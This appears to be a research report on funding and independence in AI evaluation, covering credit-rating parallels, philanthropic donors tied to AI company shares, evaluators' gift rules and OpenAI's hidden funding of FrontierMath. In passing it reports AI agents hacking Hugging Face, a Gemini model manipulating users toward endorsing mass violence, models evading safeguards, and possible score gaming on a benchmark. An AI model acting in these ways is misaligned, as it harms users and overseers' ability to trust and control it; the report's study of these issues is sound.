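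Credit rating agencies originally charged investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974, so for four years they rated the same bonds while different parties paid them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

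On average, ratings rose by about a fifth of a category, which saved an issuer roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest. They rose only for issuers that probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, so S&P probably hadn't just become more generous to everyone. But the higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, because S&P could have been too harsh before.

In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that firms that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on those firms' bonds.

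The investments at the centre of the crisis were much more complex than ordinary corporate bonds. They included collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many debts and sell claims on them in layers of differing risk. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's CDO ratings. It found that the agency's internal surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had staff who could have produced better ratings than the ones it sold.

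But payment by issuers can't explain the whole failure. Agencies had charged issuers for about three decades before mortgage ratings went so badly wrong, which is why Skreta and Veldkamp looked to the growing complexity of the investments. Ownership also seems to have had an effect. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found that from 2001 to 2010 Moody's rated companies more favorably than S&P did when Moody's two largest shareholders had important investments in them. Issuers paid both agencies, so the payment model doesn't explain the difference.

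When investors pay for credit ratings instead of issuers, regulation can still give the payer an interest in high ratings. Many financial institutions must hold more capital, as a cushion against losses, if they buy bonds with low ratings, so they may welcome an inflated rating on a bond that pays high interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

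The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends payment by issuers as the least biased of the available models. It cites the fact that higher-rated mortgage investments and CDOs defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones, even through the crisis. This shows that the ratings contained some information, but a ranking can be correct even when every rating is too optimistic. If 10% of the investments rated safest failed and 50% of the riskier ones did, the ranking would be correct, but people who bought the first group as almost risk-free would still have been badly misled.

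The evidence suggests that payment by issuers raised ratings modestly on ordinary bonds and probably more on complex ones. It is not strong enough to show that the payment model was the main cause of the crisis.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drug trials and pollution audits use agreed measures. In Gujarat, a second laboratory could sample the same chimney by the same method, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare the result with a legal limit. AI evaluation has no comparable limit for most dangers, and Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that its standards were still emerging. If two evaluators disagree about a model, one may be biased, but they may also have used different but reasonable tests, or the company may have changed the model between tests. A second AI evaluation would therefore be much less likely than Gujarat's re-checks to reveal a payer's influence.

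Agreed measures would help, but they aren't enough. In medicine, sponsored trials did as well as others on the standard checks and still came out more favourable to the sponsor. Aviation had detailed standards and compulsory certification, but Brundage and colleagues note that the American regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the staff who were supposed to represent the regulator inside Boeing said they felt undue pressure from management.

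The lack of mandatory rules has a more mixed effect. Plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit or risk losing their water and electricity, so they had a strong incentive to buy the cheapest report that would satisfy the regulator. Outside testing of AI was still largely voluntary when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it. A company that volunteers for a test may really want to know the answer, much as a drug company needs accurate animal studies before it pays for human trials. If it releases a dangerous model because a test wrongly found it safe, it may face lawsuits and lose customers. For now, AI companies probably have less reason to pay for false results than Gujarat's factories did.

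AI companies also have less need for false reports, because a company that is free to refuse a test can avoid a bad result by not commissioning it or by limiting what the evaluator examines. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators as dependent on the companies' goodwill. The 29% of false readings in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to how often AI evaluators misreport. Missing evidence is probably the greater danger in AI, and comparing published findings would not reveal it. Honest reports also do less good when testing is voluntary. In Gujarat, accurate audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to impose severe penalties.

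An auditor with few customers also has more to lose if one leaves. More than 30 audit firms served several hundred plants in the Gujarat experiment, whereas an AI evaluator has only a handful of frontier companies as potential customers, so losing one could be serious. Brundage and colleagues draw the same lesson from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the auditor strong reasons to keep it happy. There are also few AI evaluators, so each one's reputation is more visible, which gives it some reason to resist pressure. Duflo and colleagues make this point about auditors generally, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable without a regulator.

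Because of these differences, none of the effect sizes can be safely applied to AI. Calculating an AI equivalent of the 1.27 from drug trials would require many pairs of similar evaluations, one funded by a company and one not, and few such pairs exist because outsiders rarely get the same access. It is safer to infer that the effect would have the same direction in AI, since that direction appeared in industries with very different products and rules.

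If AI evaluations were compulsory, companies could no longer avoid a bad result by declining the test, so they would have more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Credit ratings are the closest precedent. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out in *The Value of Ratings* that ratings can have large effects even if they convey no information, because regulations and investment rules depend on them. If legislators required a passing evaluation before anyone had agreed on what counts as a pass, AI companies would have the same motive as the factories to buy a good report, and a re-check would be less likely to expose it.

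## What do philanthropic donors favour, and does their AI wealth matter?

A philanthropic donor has no AI model to sell, so a grant seems less likely to bias an evaluation than a fee from the company being evaluated. But a handful of donors supply most of the money, they have firm views about which risks matter, and some of the largest have ties to AI company shares.

### Who gives, and how much

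Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. It finds and investigates projects, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animals. More than $200 million of that came from other donors.

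The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest of donors' published grants and announcements, counts 226 AI safety grants in Coefficient Giving's public records for 2025. They were worth about $400 million in total, an average of roughly $1.8 million each.

| Donor | What it is | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser and grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
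| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
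| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |

The $35 million matches the $34.92 million given in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Longview's figure for 2026 is a rougher estimate, double what it added to the running total on its website in the first half of the year. The figures also count a little money twice, because some donors give to other donors.

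With the smaller donors in the digest included, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the total in 2025 and may supply a little over half in 2026. Its giving is growing fast, but the other donors' combined giving is growing faster. About a fifth of the expected increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation.

### How a grant begins and ends

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by one of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking leads, describes three ways to get a grant. A group can apply, often in answer to a call for proposals, and the grant investigator may reshape the project. A past grantee can get a renewal, and the best performers may get much more than before. Staff can also spot a gap, design a project to fill it and recruit someone to run it. Coefficient Giving has been shifting towards this third route, and it closed one of its calls for proposals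 to free up staff. The projects it wanted to create included a scorecard of AI companies and more specialised third-party auditors.

So the donor sometimes decides that an evaluator should exist and who should lead it. Without the donor, the evaluator might never exist, since readers won't pay for one. But choosing the leader is a strong form of the selection that Holman and Bruner simulated with drug companies. A donor that recruits founders whose judgement it trusts will tend to get organisations that see the risks as it does, even if it never comments on their work.

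Few people make these choices. According to the post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

A good group can also go unfunded for mundane reasons. According to the post, the group may want other donors, its next project may fall below Coefficient Giving's bar for value, it may have had a grant too recently to be reconsidered, or no one may have had time to review it. A group whose renewal is late therefore can't easily tell whether it has displeased the donor or is still waiting for a review. Outsiders can't tell either, so it's hard to test any accusation that a donor dropped a group because of its findings.

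The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads the decision more widely. Its 2025 round had twelve recommenders. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that they and Tallinn estimated how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and that the grant sizes came from both sets of estimates. The fund also published recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for, so that other donors could fund them. These give outsiders a partial record of worthwhile projects he didn't fully fund.

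The announcement *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that taking applications from anyone brings in projects "nobody thought to ask for". A donor that recruits founders for gaps it has already identified will miss those projects.

### What gets money and what doesn't

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists work it is proud to have funded. The list includes Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators use before models are released; LAB-Bench, a similar test for biology; and Epoch AI's data on AI trends. It also includes Redwood Research, which studies how to control a model that is trying to evade its safeguards, and training programmes whose graduates have gone to AI companies and governments. The stated aim is to reduce worst-case risks. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* similarly asked researchers in 2025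 to prepare for AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

These priorities grew partly out of the donor's own research. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated whether advanced AI would come soon, develop fast, have big effects and be dangerous. Its reports included forecasts and Carlsmith's studies of AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers. The team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow its reasoning and point out mistakes, even if they didn't trust the staff. Few donors explain themselves so fully, but a donor that also writes some of a field's central texts can set the field's questions through its research as well as its grants.

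Everyday harms get less attention. The list has nothing on chatbot addiction or the loss of skills, which *Brainrot* describes as overlooked. But Coefficient Giving is widening its scope. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) publicises a Coefficient Giving call for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, with $10–30 million available. The OpenAI Foundation, a major shareholder in OpenAI, has put AI's effects on young people on its agenda, so it may pay for research on whether products like OpenAI's harm teenagers.

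Good Ventures also declines some projects that Coefficient Giving would recommend. Coefficient Giving gives the example of certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. It tells new donors that it can typically find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If that's right, some of the best available work lacks money because of who the main donor is. Coefficient Giving also concedes that it was slow to see that technical safety research had become more valuable, while a smaller fund was already paying for some.

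### How the need for renewal can narrow the questions

Imagine an evaluator with a budget of $2 million, of which one donor supplies $1.5 million. Its staff think they have a 90% chance of renewal if they keep to the donor's usual subjects, and an 80% chance if they spend part of the year on a question the donor has never shown interest in. The unfamiliar question then has an expected cost of

(0.90 − 0.80) × $1.5 million = $150,000,

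which might be a researcher's salary. It also adds ten percentage points to the chance that the organisation has to close. If the donor supplied only $500,000, the expected cost would be $50,000, and losing the grant would mean cuts but probably not closure.

The donor in this example has given no instruction and might have welcomed the study. Nobody wrote a proposal for it, so the donor's files would contain no rejected proposal and a search for interference would find nothing.

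Some evidence suggests that grantees think this way. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He acknowledges that he would gain if wealthy donors spread their money around, because he advises them and runs his own fund. His anecdote also doesn't show whether anyone dropped a project as a result.

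Lewars argues that a donor is too dominant if no other could take over as a grantee's main source of money. This is a better test than counting donors, since ten small donors can't replace a $20 million grant. He also says that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other donor. That was roughly true in 2025, with Longview as an exception. Estimates for 2026 suggest Coefficient will give about three times as much as Longview and four times as much as the OpenAI Foundation.

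Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, and Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests and studies AI models: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a research centre at Georgetown University, and a fund supported by the AI companies' industry body. These sources are not fully separate, because Coefficient Giving has also supported the Georgetown centre.

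Adding donors who can each act alone makes a harmful project more likely to be funded, because it needs support from only the most optimistic of them. If each of ten independent donors has a 5% chance of misjudging such a project and funding it, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. Lewars takes this objection seriously and favours a handful of large donors who compare notes. That reduces the risk, but donors who compare notes closely may also come to share blind spots.

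### Do donors, companies and evaluators form one network?

Bak-Coleman thinks the problem is larger than any one donor. He was responding to an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, said AI companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". He says that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities create organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and that people move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI and then at Longview before he co-founded Guidelight, a member of the forum.

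Bak-Coleman asks readers to picture the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, "Carboniferous Giving" as the donor and "Cleaner Futures" as the evaluator. He doubts that a reasonable outsider would trust Cleaner Futures to oversee the oil companies, even if no one had ever pressured it. He anticipates the reply that some investors have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs, but the good conduct of individuals doesn't answer his objection, which is to the structure and how it looks from outside.

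Philanthropic funders do have ties to AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported on one of the closest, Anthropic's hiring of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He later led work on the version of its safety policy that Anthropic published in February 2026. Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. The OpenAI Foundation also hired a Coefficient Giving employee to lead its work on disease.

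These moves show that the donor and the company value similar people. They may also give grantmakers who hope to work at Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with it. But neither Karnofsky's move nor Carlsmith's shows that a grant or a finding changed. Bak-Coleman warns that his map of the field is incomplete. A line on such a map can also stand for either a grant of many millions or a past job as an adviser, so counting the lines reveals little about anyone's power over a result.

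The oil comparison also holds only if the donor wants the companies to look safe. Moskovitz and Tuna's staff took up AI because they feared a catastrophe, and a donor with that fear might be happier with an evaluator that finds danger. Some of the evaluators' political critics make this complaint. The same ties could therefore lead evaluators to go easy on a company or to exaggerate what its technology can do, and a map of them can't show which.

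### Testing the replies

Defenders of philanthropic donors can point out that these donors have no product to protect, often leave editorial control with the grantee, and pay for work critical of AI companies.

The argument about products is right but incomplete, because a donor with no product can still own shares in a company that has one. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger insists that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and says it lacks the companies' personal stakes in their rivalry.

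Several grantees have firm rules on editorial control. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, for example, rules out any money that would give a funder control over its publications or put a subject off limits. Such a rule protects a finished report from its funder, but it does little to reduce the pressure to please a funder that can decline to renew its grant.

Donors do sometimes pay for criticism. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a FAR.AI test in which Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge, a much smaller donor than those in the table, gave $500,000 for FAR.AI's further work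 on manipulation. FAR.AI's supporters also include the industry-backed fund, which evidently didn't stop it from exposing this flaw in Google's model.

However, Google competes with Anthropic, so an Anthropic shareholder had nothing to lose from that finding. A harder test would be whether an evaluator that depends on Anthropic shareholders for funding publishes a damaging finding about Anthropic.

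Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025. The following summer, OpenAI brought Redwood in as one of two outside groups to analyse how OpenAI's own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Berger says this kind of expertise clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, which is plausible. But OpenAI chose the investigators, so the case is better evidence of what donors make possible than of how freely a grantee can criticise a company.

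The most direct accusation against a donor comes from Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, she said that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The lack of funding is equally consistent with a judgement that public campaigns for a pause achieve little or backfire. Telling these explanations apart would require the donor's internal assessment or a comparison with similar campaigns aimed at a different company.

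Tallinn's giving fits poorly with the idea that investors protect their holdings. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, according to the company's announcement. Yet his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as the *AI safety funder bulletin* summarises them, include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Several of these would probably lower the value of Anthropic's shares.

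Coefficient Giving is the primary funder of Transformer, a publication about AI. Transformer disclosed this in its article and still printed Elmore's accusation and a discussion of groupthink among the donor's grantees. The article is only one example, but it shows that at least one grantee felt able to publish criticism of its main donor.

These cases are evidence against the idea that donors simply shield AI companies. Groupthink remains a concern, because a donor can fund fierce criticism of companies while funding only people who worry about the same few dangers. Donors have a clearer effect on which questions their grantees ask than on what they conclude.

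### When the donor's wealth is AI stock

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and its shares began trading the next day. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out what Anthropic, its employees and its founders have promised to give away.

| Promise | Approximate value | Share price used | What could delay or reduce it |
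|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund: 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company | $74 billion | $87.64 | No timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | $95 | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match, up to three shares for each one pledged | $53 billion | $95 | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| 80% of the seven founders' shares | $112 billion | $83 | Not legally binding; sales restricted for up to a year |

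TechCrunch estimated that the total without the founders' pledge was about $156 billion at $95 a share. At the closing price two trading days later, it was about $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is thirty times the value of Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants in 2025.

The value of the founders' pledge rose even more. A month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had valued it at the latest private price. By the flotation it was worth about 40% more, although the founders were still promising 80%.

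When Anthropic's share price rises, the Public Benefit Fund's existing shares gain value, and the board may also add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% increase in value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 sale price. At $83 the fund's shares are worth about $70 billion. At $124.50 they would be worth about $105 billion, and if the board added the extra 2%, worth roughly $42 billion, the fund would more than double.

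Much of this wealth will go to causes other than AI, and some may never be given away. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a rough projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that wealth from the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. The projection assumes that donors spend about 10% of their charitable assets each year, but the historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. Still, even 1% of $37 billion would be $370 million, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants in 2025.

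Some of this AI wealth may well go to evaluators. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Yet Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do these reviews, because many people in both groups belong to the same social circles. An evaluator that owns no Anthropic shares but gets a third of its income from people who do might satisfy the policy's wording but not its purpose.

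Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations, meaning that its budget rises and falls with their share prices. This probably gives an individual evaluator little reason to soften a report, since one report will rarely move a trillion-dollar company's share price much. The evaluator has more reason to worry about offending its donors, who work at the company. Share prices matter more for the field as a whole, because a crash in AI shares would shrink funding for scrutiny across many organisations at once, perhaps just as the companies were cutting their own safety spending.

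### What the main donors hold

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to the company's announcement. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures) also invested. Four of the six donors in the first table are therefore early Anthropic investors or get their money from one. A fifth, the OpenAI Foundation, owns part of OpenAI. The sixth, Longview, has no known stake and passes on other people's money. The announcement doesn't break down the total by investor, and any of them could have bought or sold shares since.

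Moskovitz and Tuna have said the most about their AI wealth. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes the newspaper's report that the stake was likely to be worth billions. Moskovitz used to attend Anthropic's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, and he has said publicly that he worries the company and AI in general are moving too fast.

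The size of the stake is uncertain. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts it at $500 million in 2025, but a wiki is poor evidence for a private holding. The figure is at least compatible with "billions" now, because Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026 alone.

The transfer addresses one concern, since the couple can't spend the gains on themselves. But the nonprofit can give away more if Anthropic's shares rise, so anyone who hopes for its grants still stands to benefit from Anthropic's success. Because the couple haven't named the nonprofit, outsiders can't check whether it funds evaluators, whether it has sold any shares or who makes these decisions. If it is an American charity, outsiders should be able to find some of this in its public tax returns once they know its name.

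A donor can also have a financial stake in an AI company without favouring it. Moskovitz gave money to OpenAI in its early years but fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial.

### Two rules for gifts from AI employees

METR and Transluce both evaluate frontier models but have opposite rules about gifts from the people who build those models. METR cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. This is stricter than the position it gave Transformer in March 2026, when it said it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, but was usually more restrictive in practice.

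Transluce accepts gifts from these employees and discloses how much of its income they provide. In 2025 Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees 6%. All the gifts were unrestricted, and Transluce received nothing directly from the companies. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a company from evaluating that company's systems. When it publishes results, it discloses whether the company, its close competitors or their employees have given it money.

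Both rules have gaps. METR's wording doesn't cover an investor, or a former employee who still owns shares. Nor does it clearly cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR. Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for the company when they gave, so its 38% could understate how much of its income comes from AI wealth. It also gives percentages without the number of donors, so readers can't tell whether losing one donor would remove a large share of its income. Under Anthropic's matching scheme, an employee's gift could now bring in up to three times as many shares from the company itself, and Transluce would have to decide whether to count those as money from Anthropic.

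To estimate how much a fall in AI companies' share prices would affect an evaluator with Transluce's mix of income, suppose the evaluator receives $10 million a year, share prices fall by 80%, and gifts from the companies' employees fall by the same proportion.

| Source of income | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees | $3.2 million | $0.64 million |
| OpenAI employees | $0.6 million | $0.12 million |
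| Everyone else | $6.2 million | $6.2 million |
| **Total** | **$10 million** | **$6.96 million** |

The evaluator would lose about 30% of its income (0.38 × 0.80). If only Anthropic's shares fell, it would lose about 26%. The real loss could be smaller if employees had already sold shares and set the proceeds aside for charity, or larger if frightened donors stopped giving.

A boom would make a later crash more dangerous. If employees' gifts first tripled while everything else stayed the same, they would make up about 65% of income, and the same 80% fall would cost the evaluator more than half its budget. An organisation that expects such swings could treat gifts of AI stock as one-off money and save some, so that the salaries of its permanent staff don't depend on the share price.

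METR's rule removes the direct exposure, but an evaluator can still be exposed through other donors. If one donor supplied 40% of an evaluator's income and kept half its wealth in AI shares, an 80% fall in those shares would reduce the donor's wealth by 40%. If its giving shrank in proportion, the evaluator would lose 16% of its income without having accepted a gift from an AI employee. As AI employees provide more of the available money, an evaluator that follows the rule also turns down more funding and has to rely more heavily on its remaining donors.

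## What happens when an AI company pays for research or a benchmark?

An AI company that pays for research directly can own the results, write secrecy into a contract or move its own staff off a subject. A donor with AI shares usually lacks these powers. Direct payment also differs from the free access that METR accepts and the gifts from AI company employees that Transluce takes.

The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create. A trusted mathematics test measures ability rather than danger, but it helps show how fast AI's abilities are growing, which people need to know to judge how soon AI might become dangerous.

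### How the funding stayed hidden

Epoch AI approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical help, according to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly naming it as the funder. Epoch AI asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't get an answer in time, so the first paper, dated 7 November, didn't mention OpenAI.

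On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, that scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had scored above 2%. Epoch AI revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). For the six weeks before the revision, readers had no way of knowing that an AI company had supported the test. Epoch AI didn't disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers until January 2025, after one of its contractors complained in public.

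More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems. They had promised to keep them confidential, and most thought that only Epoch AI would use them, according to the contractor's complaint. The contract stopped Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, but Epoch AI concedes that it was free to tell every contributor that an AI company was paying, and that many never heard this. Those who didn't know had no chance to object to helping an AI company, or to charge it more than they would a nonprofit.

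### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI received the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of 50. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its maker has seen than on comparable held-out ones, seeing the solutions probably helped.

Epoch AI was still finishing the held-out set in January 2025, so it couldn't have used the set to check the score OpenAI announced in December 2024. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score but that the organization couldn't vouch for it yet.

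*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. A company can also benefit without training on them, for example by testing twenty experimental versions of a model on the problems and keeping whichever changes raised the score, much as Meta tested private versions on Chatbot Arena. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. That would rule out this use too, but outsiders can't confirm it.

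OpenAI's rivals had no such access. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Without that permission, Google can find out only how many problems its model solved, while OpenAI can study most of the ones its own model got wrong.

### Why the two o3 scores differed

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of OpenAI's o3, which solved only about 10% of the problems, as Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3*. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, had already called the December presentation "manipulative and disgraceful", and the new figure seemed to support him.

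There are several innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have let the model use more computing power on each problem, or given it better software for using tools and checking its work (a scaffold). OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

The larger set can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means that o3 solved about 45. If all 45 were still in the larger set and the released model had solved them and nothing else, it would have scored

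45 / 290 ≈ 15.5%,

which is still well above 10%. The rest probably came from differences in the model and the computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, had tried the December version. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes its view that the public o3 was "a different model", and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. It also found that the released model did significantly worse on its own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Seeing the answers to FrontierMath could hardly have caused that drop.

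The episode proves that OpenAI's funding stayed hidden and that OpenAI had access its rivals lacked. It doesn't prove that OpenAI falsified a score or that its access raised one. But the April test didn't rule out that access raised a score, because OpenAI had solutions to most of the 290 problems, which were private only in the sense that Epoch AI hadn't published them. Montti reported that in January Glazer had promised a stricter, "airtight" test of o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen.

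Epoch AI has since published separate scores for some later models. They cover a main set of problems and a smaller, harder one.

| Model and set | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, harder set | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, harder set | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, main set | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On the harder set, both models did better on the problems whose answers OpenAI didn't have, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* finds no evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro was over-fitted, meaning tuned to the problems its maker had seen. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten percentage points better on the problems OpenAI had seen. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says the difference isn't statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems,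 the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points better on the held-out problems to about 25 points better on the ones OpenAI had seen, so the result is compatible with no advantage or with a large one.

The held-out problems may also be easier or harder than the rest. Epoch AI could check this by comparing scores on the two groups for a model from another company that has seen neither. If Google's model also scored 30 points higher on the held-out part of the harder set, those problems would be easier, and the pattern in OpenAI's scores would no longer count as evidence against over-fitting.

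### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to publish the same information without being asked. It appears to have kept the promise to publish. It now states on the benchmark's pages that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and it gives the exact number of problems and solutions OpenAI holds in the GPT-5.4 results.

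Epoch AI got better terms in a later contract. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid it to test the Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 problems in the harder set, or 2%. Network errors affected eight of the problems, and Epoch AI generally marked those as wrong rather than favor its client.

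Access to FrontierMath is still unequal despite the disclosure, but OpenAI's competitors use the test anyway. Epoch AI lists a 2026 project with Google DeepMind to evaluate a mathematical assistant on FrontierMath. Epoch AI also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it has a financial interest in the industry's success beyond its contracts.

### Which subjects company researchers study

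OpenAI bought FrontierMath from outsiders, but companies have much more say over the research their own employees do. Strauss and colleagues' comparison of five AI companies with six universities gives some idea of which subjects that control favours. The rates below come from their counts of papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images), which cover work on products as well as safety.

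| Subject | Papers per 1,000 at universities | Papers per 1,000 at companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy, such as made-up facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |

Company researchers wrote about accuracy twice as often as academics did, but about misinformation only about a third as often. We would expect this pattern if commercial interests guided their choice of topics. Customers notice when a chatbot gets something wrong and may stop paying, while misinformation mostly hurts people who never bought the product.

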